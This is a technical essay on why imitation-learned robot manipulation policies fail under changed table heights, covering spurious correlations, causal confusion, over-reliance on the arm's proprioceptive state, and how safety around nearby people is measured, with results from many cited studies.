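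The result depends on the penalty used in training. If the penalty also covers b, the best solution is w = 0.4 and b = 0.5, and the error at 0.72 m falls to 4.8 cm. Without any penalty, v would keep its random initial value, and the policy might raise its grasp whenever someone came near.

The example also wrongly implies that a policy will ignore every factor that stayed constant in training. The lighting and the pink mat were constant in the DeepMind demonstrations, yet coloured lights and backgrounds still reduced the hybrid policy's success. An image doesn't supply each factor as a separate number with its own weight, so blue light changes the pixels that the policy uses to find the can. A weaker claim does apply to real policies, namely that demonstrations do not determine how a policy responds to a factor they never vary. That response depends on the network's design and earlier training,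 which sometimes lead the policy to handle the change well, as the VLAs that tolerated a 4 cm shift in LIBERO-RIG suggest.

### A factor that varied together with the correct action

Now suppose the demonstrations include two table heights, and a blue cloth always lies on the 0.90 m table and a pink one on the 0.80 m table. Replace the term for the person with a term for colour, where k is 1 for blue and 0 for pink:

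a = w·h + c·k + b

The correct rule (w = 1, c = 0, b = 0.02) and a rule that uses only colour (w = 0, c = 0.10, b = 0.82) both fit every demonstration. They give different outputs when the cloths change places.

| Cloth | Table height | In training? | Correct gripper height | Colour rule | Error of colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | 0.80 m | Yes | 0.82 m | 0.82 m | None |
| Blue | 0.90 m | Yes | 0.92 m | 0.92 m | None |
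| Blue | 0.80 m | No | 0.82 m | 0.92 m | 10 cm too high |
| Pink | 0.90 m | No | 0.92 m | 0.82 m | 10 cm too low |

The colour rule can make the policy over-react to colour and under-react to height. If a blue cloth replaces the pink one on the low table, the policy raises its grasp by 10 cm, even though the correct grasp hasn't changed. If the table is raised by 10 cm with the pink cloth still on it, the policy grasps at the old height, which is now 10 cm too low.

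A penalty on w² + c² does not reliably pick the correct rule, because the result depends on the units of height, which have nothing to do with grasping. With heights in metres, the penalty gives w ≈ 0.01 and c ≈ 0.10, which is almost purely the colour rule. This happens because k changes by 1 between the two tables while h changes by only 0.1, so a smaller weight on colour can account for the difference. With heights in centimetres, h changes by 10, and the same penalty gives almost purely the height rule.

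Only the cloth example contains a spurious correlation in the strict sense, an association in the training data that fails when the feature changes by itself. The blue cloth appeared with high grasps in the demonstrations, but that association breaks once somebody moves the cloth. A table height that never varied cannot be correlated with the action at all.

The two cases also need different fixes. In the cloth example, hiding the colour from the policy is enough, because height is then the only input that explains the two grasps, and fitting them forces w = 1. When the height was constant, hiding other inputs doesn't help, and the policy needs demonstrations at a second height or some other source of information about how height affects the grasp.

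### The brake light

The best-known theory of such failures concerns factors that vary with the action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, introduce it with an imagined car. A network learns to drive from images that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It can fit the recordings by braking when the light is on. When the network drives alone, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. A second network, trained with the dashboard masked, has to use the road and drives well.

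A cloned policy can rely on factors that predict the driver's action without causing it, an error called causal misidentification. These factors can be predictive because the previous observation and action influence everything in the current observation, including what plays no part in the driver's decision. Once the policy is driving, its own actions replace the driver's and the correlation breaks, even if nobody changes the scene. To cope with such shifts, a policy needs to predict what the driver would do if somebody set a factor by hand. For example, switching on the brake light by hand would not make the driver brake.

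De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They added the previous action to the policy's observation, either as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the game screen. Comparison policies had the same architecture and demonstrations but no usable record of the previous action. Both reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but the policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, the policies given the previous action had lower held-out loss but scored worse.

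The same thing had happened in an earlier driving experiment, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, whose results de Haan and colleagues reproduce. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not, but it drove worse, covering a distance of 145 instead of 269 and needing 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. Extra input also hurt the policies of Hsu and colleagues, which performed worse in new conditions when a fixed camera was added to the wrist camera.

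Statistical tests on the demonstrations cannot reliably find the true causes of the expert's actions. In one of the control tasks, each factor shared between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action. Once the previous observation and action were known, every factor shared less than 0.03 bits, including the two that determined the action. A standard test would therefore rule out all of them, because the present state followed from the past and added no information. De Haan and colleagues note that unchanging parts of a scene, such as the car's frame, have the same property. The same is true of a table that never moves. Its height determines where the gripper has to close, but a statistical test on the demonstrations would not detect this.

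Their remedy is to train one network that works with any subset of the factors hidden, then find the best subset to hide by running the policy or asking the expert. In the two control tasks, tens of trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. This would work for the cloths, where the policy could be run with colour hidden. It would not help with a constant table height, because every version of the policy would have learned from that one height.

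*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) extends the theory to influences missing from the recordings. It distinguishes variables that only the expert can observe from noise that neither the expert nor the learner can observe. The DeepMind planner's measurement of height resembles the first kind. But an unrecorded variable can mislead the learner in this way only if it varies, and the table apparently did not.

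### Correlations between batches of data

Large robot datasets can contain unintended correlations like the one between cloth colour and table height. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million episodes from many laboratories, each with its own scenes, camera positions and tasks. Of about 182,000 task instructions, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset. In simulation, three policies trained on this collection were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a coke can instead, a task that appears in only one sub-dataset, which does not contain the spoon task.

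Xing and colleagues divide the factors in an observation into those that determine the correct action, u, and the rest, v. They define shortcut learning as reliance on v, which becomes possible when u and v are statistically dependent in the training data. Their measure of dependence is

D = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

The entropy H measures in bits how varied a factor is, and the mutual information I measures how much knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about the other. D is 0 if u and v are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

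The analysis assumes that u and v are independent within each sub-dataset and that all sub-datasets count equally. For two sub-datasets with no values in common, it gives

D = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v in both sub-datasets. With one height and one colour in each batch, as in the cloth example, C is 0 and D is 1. If each batch had four equally common heights and four equally common shades of cloth, each entropy would be 2 bits, C would be 8 and D would fall to one third.

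According to the proof, the ratio falls only because its denominator grows, while I stays at exactly one bit however varied the batches are. The cloth still reveals which batch a demonstration came from. But if a batch contains four heights, knowing the batch is no longer enough to fit the grasps, and the policy has to use the height itself to remove the remaining error.

A second formula covers sub-datasets that share some values. It sets an upper limit on D of

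1 − C / (C + 4 − S)

where S adds up the probabilities of the shared values and ranges from 0 to 4. The formula has a flaw, because it gives a shared value full credit even if the value is very rare in one of the batches. Suppose 99% of the first batch has the low table and 99% has the pink cloth, independently of each other, and the second batch has the high table and the blue cloth at the same rates. Both heights and both colours then occur in both batches, so S is 4 and the limit is zero. Yet colour still matches height in 98% of the combined demonstrations, and D is about 0.86. Overlap between batches does weaken a spurious correlation, but the mismatched combinations have to be reasonably common.

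The experiments are better evidence for the general idea than this formula is. In simulated tasks with a bowl and a plate, Xing and colleagues trained policies on two batches of data, each with its own range of camera angles and its own bowl positions. They then tested the policies with each batch's camera angles paired with the other's bowl positions. Policies trained on narrow, widely separated ranges of angles relied completely on the camera angle and never succeeded. When the ranges were wider or closer together, the policies relied on the angle less and sometimes succeeded. Adding bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not the diffusion policy, which was given no language instructions.

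More variety in the training data can also make generalisation worse. When each of ten tasks had its own camera angle, instead of all ten sharing two, one VLA's success on swapped pairings of task and angle fell to zero. The same could happen if a team added table heights to its data by recording each task at a different height. The policy could then infer the height from the task instead of learning to see it.

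Xing and colleagues trained π0 on a real arm, with one instruction filmed only from the left and another only from the right. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and often carried out the wrong instruction. After they added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both sides, success rose to 75% and the policy stopped carrying out the wrong instruction, although the new data contained neither of the swapped pairings. With ten trials per pairing, chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in a thousand experiments.

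When they surveyed the data, they also found that in one sub-dataset from Berkeley, human activity changed the background at the same times as the task changed. A policy trained on those recordings could learn to use people in the background as a cue to the task, and a person who appeared at another time might then disrupt it.

Breaking a correlation does not guarantee that the policy learns the right rule. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, to pick a named object from among five in simulation. When objects could lie anywhere on the table, location no longer identified the object, but the policy succeeded in only 2% of trials even after 100,000 demonstrations, so something other than that correlation caused the failure.

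### The same argument in linear algebra

The argument in *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) covers both the constant table and the cloths, although the paper applies it only to correlated factors. In its example, a robot is taught to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl, and it may instead learn to reach for a spot next to the bowl.

Let each row of a matrix M hold the inputs from one demonstration, and let U hold the corresponding actions. A linear policy with weights W fits the demonstrations if MW = U. If W* is the correct set of weights, then W* + V fits equally well for any V that satisfies MV = 0. In new conditions M changes, so MV, which is the policy's error, may no longer be zero.

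Such a V exists only if one column of M is an exact linear combination of the others, not whenever the inputs have a non-zero correlation, as Dai and colleagues say. If the bowl were beside the cup most of the time but not always, enough noise-free demonstrations would determine the weights. But real demonstrations are noisy and finite, so a near-perfect correlation can do almost as much harm as a perfect one.

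A constant height meets the exact condition because the constant b multiplies a column of ones, and a height column that is always 0.80 is 0.80 times that column. Changing w by −1 and b by +0.80 therefore leaves every training output unchanged but turns the correct rule into the one that ignores the table. At 0.72 m, the same change adds −0.72 + 0.80 = 0.08 m to the output, which is the 8 cm error found earlier. The cloth example also meets the condition, since its height column equals 0.80 times the column of ones plus 0.10 times the colour column.

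Dai and colleagues propose that human teachers attach markers to the objects that matter and name them aloud, so that the network learns to extract those objects' positions. This could keep a policy from relying on the cloth's colour. But if the table never moved, the marked positions would all share one height, and a network could learn to output that height regardless of its input.

### Which account fits the moved table

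The table height appears to have been constant in the DeepMind demonstrations. If so, no other cue could have been correlated with it, and neither the brake-light theory nor the analysis of separate batches explains why a policy would ignore height. The linear-algebra argument does explain this, because it does not depend on a correlation.

If the policy learned to infer an object's place in the room from its place in the image, that rule is correct wherever the object slides across the table at its original height. It fails only when the distance from camera to table changes. A defender of the spurious-correlation explanation could cite this failure as support, but the policy is using a sound rule outside its range. The link between blue cloth and high grasps is different because blue cloth was never a reason to grasp high.

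Whether a failure is called a spurious correlation affects how it gets fixed. The usual fix for a spurious correlation is to train the policy to ignore a feature, such as colour or camera angle, but a policy that ignores table height has to learn to use it.

The constant-height explanation is incomplete. The losses under coloured light suggest that the same policy over-reacted to one constant factor, even if it under-reacted to another. The mat's colour may also have changed in the table-height trials, which could have caused some over-reaction there too. The arm's joint readings varied with the correct action during training, so the policy could have learned a shortcut from that correlation.

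### Measuring the reaction

To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter needs to record where the gripper goes. They would keep the object, its place on the table and the arm's starting pose the same, and change one factor. If the table rises 5 cm and the gripper still closes at its old height, the policy has under-reacted. If only the mat changes and the gripper closes somewhere else, the policy has over-reacted.

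Testing several table heights is better than testing two, because the experimenter can then plot the gripper's closing height against the table's height. The slope corresponds to w in the linear example, and is 1 for a policy that follows the table exactly and 0 for one that ignores it. Diffusion policies can produce different movements from the same images, so each condition needs either repeated runs or the same starting noise. The experimenter should also measure the first action chunk separately, before the policy receives any new images.

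Simpler measures can also help narrow down why a policy fails. Emukpere and colleagues also ran a test in which each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two at test time. Success fell from 44% to zero. The arm grasped an object in 31% of trials, down from 57%, but the hand ended within 5 cm of the named object in only 2%, down from 100%. The arm could still grasp, but it went to the wrong place. The test would need to record where the hand ended up to show that it went to the places it had learned for that object.

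The stored data may already contain part of the answer for the DeepMind policies. The demonstrations the team collected for retraining pair images taken at the new table height with movements that worked there. Running the original policy on those images, without a robot, would show whether its outputs stayed at the old height, shifted part of the way, or scattered in all directions. Scattered outputs would mean that the unfamiliar images had disrupted the policy more generally. Majumdar and colleagues report success rates and distances between embeddings. An embedding can show that the policy registered a change, but not where the arm went.

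## When the policy relies on the arm's position instead of the camera

If an object always lies at the same height, a robot can close its gripper at the right height without seeing where the object is. In the demonstrations, the arm's sensors give about the same reading for the gripper's position at every grasp, so a policy can learn to descend to that reading and close the gripper. Experiments on real robots show that relying on this reading can reduce success to zero when the table moves. Other policies receive the same readings but hardly use them.

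### Two ways to find the same height

Take the table from the earlier linear example, which is 80 cm high, with the correct grasp at 82 cm. Suppose the policy outputs a relative movement a, up or down. It can get this movement from the image by estimating d, the distance the gripper still has to descend. It can also get it from the arm's reported height z, because the remaining movement is always 82 − z. A policy may mix the two:

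a = −(1 − m)·d + m·(82 − z)

The number m, between 0 and 1, is how much the policy relies on the arm's reading. At the training height, d always equals z − 82, so both terms give the same movement and every value of m fits the demonstrations.

Estimates of distance from an image contain errors, however, while the arm's reading is nearly exact. If the errors are independent, with variance V for the visual estimate and N for the reading, the squared loss is lowest at

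m = V / (V + N)

When N is close to zero, the best m is close to 1, so minimising the loss makes the policy rely mainly on the arm's reading, even if the cameras show the object quite well.

If the table drops by 8 cm, a policy with m = 1 stops 8 cm above the correct grasp, and one with m = 0.5 stops 4 cm above it. Taking images more often does not help, because the arm settles where the two terms cancel, and a new image does not change that position.

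### Picking up a pen at three table heights

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a two-armed robot. They further trained an existing model, π0, on 300 demonstrations of putting a pen into a holder. In every demonstration the table was 80 cm high and the holder was in the same place, while the pen's position varied within a limited area. The policy received images from overhead and wrist cameras and output relative movements of the gripper. The team ran 30 trials at each of three table heights.

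| Version of the policy | 72 cm | 80 cm (training height) | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With proprioceptive state | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| With the reported height shifted to match the table | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| With random noise added to the reported height | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Without state | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Without state, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

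The shifted reading is the most informative of these changes. With the table 10 cm higher, subtracting 10 cm from the arm's reported height gives the policy the reading it would have had in training at the same distance from the tabletop. The robot then succeeded every time, even though the images still showed the table at the wrong height, so unfamiliar images cannot explain the original failures. The result also suggests that the policy had under-reacted to the table's move, because correcting the reading by exactly that distance was enough to make the grasp succeed.

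The test does not show that this policy could detect the table's height visually. The experimenters knew the height and supplied it through the state, so a policy with m = 1 would pass without getting any height information from its cameras.

The team added noise to the reported height, a random error of up to 5 cm in either direction, as data augmentation. This makes the reading a worse guide to the correct movement, so training favours a policy that also uses its images. Errors spread evenly over that range have a variance of about 8.3 cm². If the visual estimate is typically off by 1 cm, the best m falls from nearly 1 to about 0.11, and a 10 cm change in table height causes an error of about 1 cm. If the visual estimate is off by 2 cm, the same change causes an error of about 3 cm. Noise should therefore help more when the cameras give a better view, but it should rarely remove the problem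 completely.

Removing the state forces the policy to use its images, and success at both new heights shows that the images contained enough information. The remaining failures at 90 cm probably came from the camera's narrow view. The ordinary wrist camera covers 87 by 58 degrees. Pointing straight down, it would see about 57 by 33 cm of the table from a height of 30 cm, but only 38 by 22 cm from 20 cm. A camera covering 120 degrees each way would see 69 by 69 cm from 20 cm. With two of these wider cameras, one above the gripper and one below, success at 90 cm rose from 17 to 29 trials. Chance would produce such a difference in about four of 10,000 experiments.

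Better cameras did not help while the policy still received the state. π0 failed every trial at both new heights when it had both the wide-angle pair and the state. Zhao and colleagues also trained the policy on demonstrations at ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm, with 30 at each. The policy with state then succeeded in only 12% of trials at 72 and 90 cm. Both test heights lie outside the new range, so we can infer little about heights within it, but training at ten heights did not make the policy reliable 3 cm below or 6 cm above that range.

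The pattern held for other tasks and networks. Across three pick-and-place tasks, removing the state and adding the wide-angle cameras raised average success at new table heights from 0% to 85%. In shirt folding, where the team moved the robot's arms sideways instead of changing the table's height, removing the state raised success from 18% to 83%. Two smaller networks trained on the same wide-angle views showed similar gains on the pen task. Success at the new heights rose from 0% to 87% for a diffusion policy and from 0% to 93% for ACT, a transformer that predicts chunks of actions.

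The state-free policy with one ordinary wrist camera succeeded in 47 of 60 trials at the new heights, or 78%, but a later comparison of cameras gives 87% for what looks like the same arrangement. The team made some of the views in that comparison by cropping wide-angle images, which may explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy is small compared with the gap between 0 and 30 successes.

### Why the movements have to be relative to the gripper

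Removing the state was not enough. When the state-free pen policy output absolute gripper positions, it succeeded in every trial at 80 cm and in none at the other heights. If the gripper and table both rise by 10 cm, the wrist image stays the same but the correct absolute target rises by 10 cm. Without a reading of its own height, the policy cannot work out the new target from that image. The correct movement relative to the gripper's current position is the same at both heights.

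Predicting relative changes in the joint angles also failed in every trial at a new height. How far a given change in angle moves the hand depends on the arm's pose. For an arm segment half a metre long, rotating 5 degrees upwards from horizontal raises its end by 4.4 cm, but the same rotation starting from 60 degrees above horizontal raises it by only 2 cm. Failure in every trial is still surprising given this geometry alone, since the policy could use later images to correct part of the error.

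A state-free policy, which doesn't receive the arm's position as input, can still fail when the table height changes if it uses an overhead camera. With the table at 100 cm, the policy never succeeded with the overhead view and always succeeded without it. Similarly, in the sponge experiment of Hsu and colleagues, the policy with a fixed camera failed more often on a raised table. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a state-free policy may become sensitive to the background and need further training after the robot and table move to a new place.

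### How the arm's reading crowds out the image

The formula for m describes the best fit after training, but the order in which a network learns may also matter. According to *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the network reduces the loss faster by using the state than by using images, because the state is short and precise, while the relevant change in an image may be only a few pixels. Once the state accounts for most of the action, little error remains to train the part of the network that processes images.

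To find out when relying on the arm's position does harm, researchers ran a simulated assembly task with a policy that used only images, and for ten time steps replaced its actions with those of a policy that also received the arm's state. The replacement made little difference while the arm was moving steadily in one direction, but reduced success when the arm had to locate a part and change its movement. This is also when a grasping robot needs to know the table's height.

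Across eight simulated tasks, adding the state in the usual way lowered average success from 73% with images alone to 63%. The team then weakened the training signal to the part of the network that processes the state whenever the movement was likely to be changing, and average success rose to 81%. The state was therefore useful, and the harm came from how the network had learned to use it. The method also helped when objects started outside the training range. In one such bin-picking task, success was 59% with images alone, 32% with the state added and 67% with the adjusted training.

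### Noise on the reported position that cost almost nothing

*LIBERO-RIG*, a simulation benchmark that varies a robot's hardware, seems to contradict the pen experiment. It added random errors to the hand position and orientation reported to each model, while the controller moving the arm still had the true values. With errors that were typically 1 cm along each axis and 2 degrees, the average success rate was 93.1%, compared with 93.2% without errors.

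That average understates the effect on models that use the state. Two of the eight models, NORA and MolmoAct, never receive it, so the noise could not affect them. Errors of 1 cm are also small enough that many grasps still succeed. In the harshest setting, with typical errors of 5 cm and 8 degrees, the six models that receive the state fell from an average of 96.2% to 91.5%. Most of the loss came from X-VLA, which dropped from 97.6% to 77.7%. π0 lost four percentage points and the other four lost two or less.

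More direct measurements also suggest that these models make little use of the arm's reported pose. In the first step of an attempt, before the arm had moved, the harshest noise in the reported pose changed OpenVLA-OFT's action by about 7% of its typical size. It changed π0.5's action no more than the model's own random sampling did. OpenVLA-OFT also kept its normal 97.0% success rate on one group of tasks when the reported pose was entirely wrong. The simulated tasks were still sensitive to real movement errors, since adding 2 cm errors to the controller's own estimate of the arm's position cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 47%.

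The form of the noise can explain only part of the difference. Random noise may be a gentler test than a moved table because its errors change direction each time and partly cancel out, while a moved table makes the position reading wrong by the same amount throughout. But under the harshest noise, a policy with m = 1 would still aim about 5 cm too high or too low in a typical observation and would miss many grasps. The tests of OpenVLA-OFT also included a position reading frozen at one value, which gives errors that do not average out.

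The training data are a more likely cause. Both studies fine-tuned π0 and gave it the state. In simulation, it succeeded in 71% of attempts after the table had moved by 10 cm, but on the real robot it never succeeded after a move of 8 or 10 cm, so the architecture alone does not determine how much a policy relies on the state. The pen policy learned one task with a fixed holder, so the arm's position nearly determined the next movement. In LIBERO, a model trains on many tasks, and the same arm position can require different movements in different tasks. Reducing the reliance on the state may take a wide variety of tasks, since a policy trained on both the pen task and a bottle task still never succeeded at new heights.

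The move from simulation to hardware could also matter, and these two studies cannot separate its effect from that of the data. A simple test, which neither study reports, would make them comparable. With the table at its normal height, an experimenter could add a constant 8 cm to the reported hand height. A policy that relies on the state would miss by up to 8 cm, while one that relies on its images would still grasp the object.

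### When the state helps

Other experiments on LIBERO give conflicting results on whether a policy needs the state. Zhao and colleagues found that π0 averaged 94.5% without it and 93.8% with it. But in *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a version without state of a VLA that generates each action chunk in one step succeeded in 34%, 18%, 44% and 2% of attempts on the four groups of tasks. *ReViP* (2026) also reports lower success rates on all four groups when existing models had their state input masked. It studies false completion, in which a policy carries on as if it had succeeded after visibly failing, and recommends rebalancing the camera and state inputs instead of removing the state.

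In *Let It Be Simple*, the state-free policy failed mainly while grasping. On recorded demonstrations, it predicted the arm's movements as accurately as the full version. From positions just before a failed grasp, the state-free policy succeeded 6% of the time, whereas the full version succeeded 94% of the time when it took over. The arm had therefore reached a position where a grasp was possible.

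The missing information may be the gripper's opening, which a policy can use to tell whether the fingers have closed. LIBERO-RIG corrupted the hand's pose but left the gripper reading intact, so a policy that relies on this reading could lose little from a wrong pose but a great deal from having no state at all. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the state-free π0 did well on the same tasks.

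Supplying the state made only a modest difference on a broader set of simulated kitchen tasks. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), a separate group, trained π0.5 without state and with five ways of supplying it. Average success on 45 tasks was 54.6% without state and between 55.7% and 57.7% with it. Only the largest gain, from writing the state into the text instruction, was statistically distinguishable from zero. That method added seven percentage points on pick-and-place tasks but less than two on doors and drawers. The kitchens and the robot's starting positions varied, so a remembered arm position would have been a poor guide, but the study did not test table heights outside the training data.

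A third option is to keep the state but measure it from a different starting point. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, tested this on a robot that slides along rails to stand up fallen bottles on shop shelves. One policy used absolute positions. A second used the rail positions minus their values at the start of the attempt, so that every attempt began at zero. The last policy received no rail positions, and its outputs were movements relative to the start of each chunk.

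| Rail positions | Success in familiar positions | Success in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5% | 0% |
| Relative to the start of the attempt | 50% | 25% |
| Not supplied | 20% | 20% |

The team stopped the absolute policy's trials in new positions because its movements were dangerous, and recorded them as failures. The second policy's lead over the third is less certain. In familiar positions, the second succeeded in 50% of trials and the third in 20%, but with what appear to be 20 trials each, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The second policy's lead is clearer in the scores for partial success, where it scored 3.3 out of 4 and the third scored 2.3.

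This method suits a robot that starts each attempt at shelf height. It would not correct for a moved table if the arm started from its usual place. For example, an arm that starts at 120 cm and grasps at 82 cm has learned to descend 38 cm. If the table is 10 cm higher, the arm should descend only 28 cm, but it still starts at 120 cm and the new encoding does not reflect the change.

### The DeepMind policies

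The policies of Majumdar and colleagues also received the arm's joint readings and were apparently trained on demonstrations from a single table height. They are diffusion policies, and in the pen task, diffusion policies given the arm's state failed completely at new heights. Relying on the joint readings is therefore a plausible cause of the fall from 65% to 10%. It would also fit the small effect of a person nearby, because someone standing beside the table does not change those readings.

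The published trials cannot confirm this, because none of them altered or removed the state. In the pen experiments, policies without state still failed completely if they output absolute joint angles or, at 100 cm, if they used an overhead camera. The DeepMind policies apparently had both features, so removing their joint readings might have changed little. They also handled objects of different heights, so remembering one grasping height would have helped them less than it helped a policy that picked up only pens. Coloured light reduced the hybrid policy's success without changing its joint readings, so that policy must have used its images.

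Shifting the readings would be harder than on the pen robot. To imitate a hand 5 cm lower, an experimenter would need to calculate the joint angles for that position and give them to the policy. Because the policy's outputs are also absolute, the experimenter would then need to convert the commanded angles to ones that place the hand 5 cm higher. If the policy then succeeded again with the table 5 cm higher, the overhead images could not be the main cause, but either the joint readings or the absolute outputs still could be. Running the original policy at the old table height with only its input readings shifted would distinguish between those two.

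## Why a person nearby left success unchanged, and what success does not measure

A person standing beside the table changes neither the arm's joint readings nor the correct grasp. This can't fully explain why success stayed roughly constant in the trials of Majumdar and colleagues, because coloured light also changes neither, yet it reduced success. Something must also have kept the person from disrupting how the policy located the object.

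### Five possible reasons

The published trials compare whole conditions, so they can't separate the possible reasons. The table gives each reason's status for the DeepMind policies.

| Possible reason | Status | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The correct grasp stays the same | True by design, but not sufficient | None needed |
| The person is away from the objects in the image, and perhaps outside the wrist camera's view | Untested | Bring the person closer in steps |
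| An image patch identifies the target | Untested | Name the target in words instead |
| The image encoders were pretrained | Untested | Train the same encoders from scratch |
| Some training images already showed people | Untested | Leave those images out of training |

The person may have left success unchanged because of where they stood. When the team edited photographs to imitate this condition, they asked the image generator to put somebody behind the platform and leave the objects on the mat unchanged. If the real person stood in the same place, they hid nothing that the robot had to grasp. But the rubbish bins, laptop and candle partly hid some objects and still had little effect on the hybrid policy's success.

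A policy may also learn to use only the relevant parts of an image. Ishida, Noguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Imitation Learning for Mobile Manipulator Focusing on Task-Related Viewpoints and Regions*, trained an attention mechanism to do this, and it raised success in changed surroundings by up to 33 percentage points. The DeepMind policies also condense each image with learned layers, but Majumdar and colleagues did not report which regions those layers weighted most heavily. The effect of background changes may also depend on the task. In *WARPED* (2026), unfamiliar background objects made almost no difference when a robot put a can on a plate, but caused missed grasps when it poured from a mug.

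The image patch could have helped by showing the policy what its target looked like, making a new object harder to mistake for it. Policies instructed in words can be much less tolerant of added objects. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), the VLA π0.5 moved a cucumber in nine of ten trials, but in only four after the experimenters added stationary distractors. On a flower-handover task, its successes fell from nine to three. Chance alone would produce a combined fall this large less than once in a thousand experiments. The robot, tasks and added objects all differed from DeepMind's, so this is only weak support for the patch explanation.

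The same result is evidence that pretraining alone is not a sufficient explanation, since π0.5's pretraining was far broader than an image encoder's. Pretraining may still help. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), the pretrained VLA π0 kept two thirds of its success when the background was randomised, while two smaller policies kept a fifth or less.

The last reason in the table, that people were already visible in training, seems the most likely to help explain why a person in particular left success unchanged. If the planner's recorded grasp was the same with and without a person in view, the loss penalised any reaction to the person.

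*Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) comes closest to repeating the DeepMind test. People moved freely in view of a standard UR5 arm and a soft robot, both controlled by VLAs. The paper reports no effect on performance "as long as the workspace is not covered or interrupted", and adds that people can also appear in the training data. It gives no trial counts for this test and does not compare training with and without people, so the result supports the DeepMind finding but does not explain it.

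### A bystander and a hand in the way

When a person is two metres from the table, the ordinary grasp is still correct, and a policy that swerved or froze would be over-reacting. If the person reaches between the gripper and the can, the robot should slow down, stop or pull back. A policy that carries on has under-reacted, just as it does when it ignores a raised table.

The DeepMind trials tested only a bystander and scored only whether the robot grasped the object. A policy that ignores bystanders but stops for hands would get the same score as one that ignores people altogether. The result is encouraging for grasping in an occupied room, but it doesn't show whether the robot would yield to a person.

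The test in *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* supports the claim that VLAs perform tasks reliably around people who keep out of the way. The paper's conclusion that VLAs are reliable in spaces shared with people is broader than that. Its exception for an interrupted workspace covers the situations in which somebody is most likely to get hurt.

A better measure counts a trial as a success only if the robot finishes the task and stays safe throughout. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) calls the probability of this "safe task success". It can't be calculated from the separate rates of task completion and collision. If a robot completes the task in 60% of trials and collides in 30%, its safe task success could be anywhere from 30%, if every collision happened in a trial where it completed the task, to 60%, if none did.

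A policy's success rate can be much higher than the rate at which it succeeds without a collision. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, ran π0.5 in simulated scenes where an object unrelated to the task moved near the arm. The policy completed 63% of episodes but only 29% without hitting that object, so more than half of the episodes that an ordinary benchmark would count as successes included a collision. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, examined 15 policies with success rates above 90% on simulated tabletop tasks and found safety violations in 18 to 28% of episodes, including excessive contact force and knocks to nearby objects. Neither study put a person in the scene, but there is no obvious reason why a policy that hits nearby objects would avoid a person's hand.

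### Training with people who get in the way

A policy can learn to yield if its demonstrations show yielding. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, built a dataset for this purpose, with 10,563 episodes, 164 hours of recording and 60 tasks. In every episode, one person shares the workspace with a two-armed robot while another controls the robot remotely. The tasks divide equally among three roles for the person:

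- A collaborator does one job together with the robot, for example lifting objects off a shelf so that the robot can dust it.
- A coworker does separate work in the same space, such as sorting bottles while the robot sorts cans.
- A supervisor directs the robot by pointing.

Song and colleagues trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on about 200 demonstrations per task. For the coworker and supervisor tasks, they also trained comparison policies on demonstrations of the same work recorded with nobody else present. They ran each policy in 20 trials with a person taking part. A trial succeeded only if the robot handled the objects correctly, followed the required order of steps, and touched neither the person nor anything the person was holding.

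Training with people helped most on the coworker tasks, where the comparison policies collided with the person much more often. The π0.5 policies trained with people succeeded in 65% of waste-sorting trials and 85% of box-packing trials. On the collaborator tasks, which have no version without a person, π0.5 succeeded in 95% of trials when serving at a table but only 45% when cleaning shelves. A typical failure on these tasks was starting the next step before the person had finished theirs.

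The team also counted how often the robot retreated when the person's arm entered its workspace. On the two coworker tasks, π0.5 retreated in all 92 of these conflicts, while GR00T N1.6 retreated in 89% on one task and 95% on the other. π0.5's record is encouraging, but 92 conflicts are too few to show that collisions are rare enough for unprotected use. If conflicts are independent, a robot with a true collision rate of 3% per conflict would get through 92 conflicts without a collision about 6% of the time. Waste sorting averaged two conflicts per trial, so a robot with that collision rate would hit somebody about once every 17 trials.

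The policy's response to people depended on what the operators did when a person approached, not just on having a person in the recordings. In an early version of the waste-sorting data, the operators paused the robot when the person approached, and the trained policy often collided with the person. When the operators pulled the arms back instead, the policy learned to avoid people. One likely reason for the difference is that a paused arm is still in the way.

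Training can also make a policy depend on a person being present. On a task where the person points to a container, the π0.5 policy trained only on demonstrations with a person present waited indefinitely when nobody was there. Adding demonstrations recorded without people fixed this, and training on both sets gave the highest success rates with and without a person on the two tasks tested.

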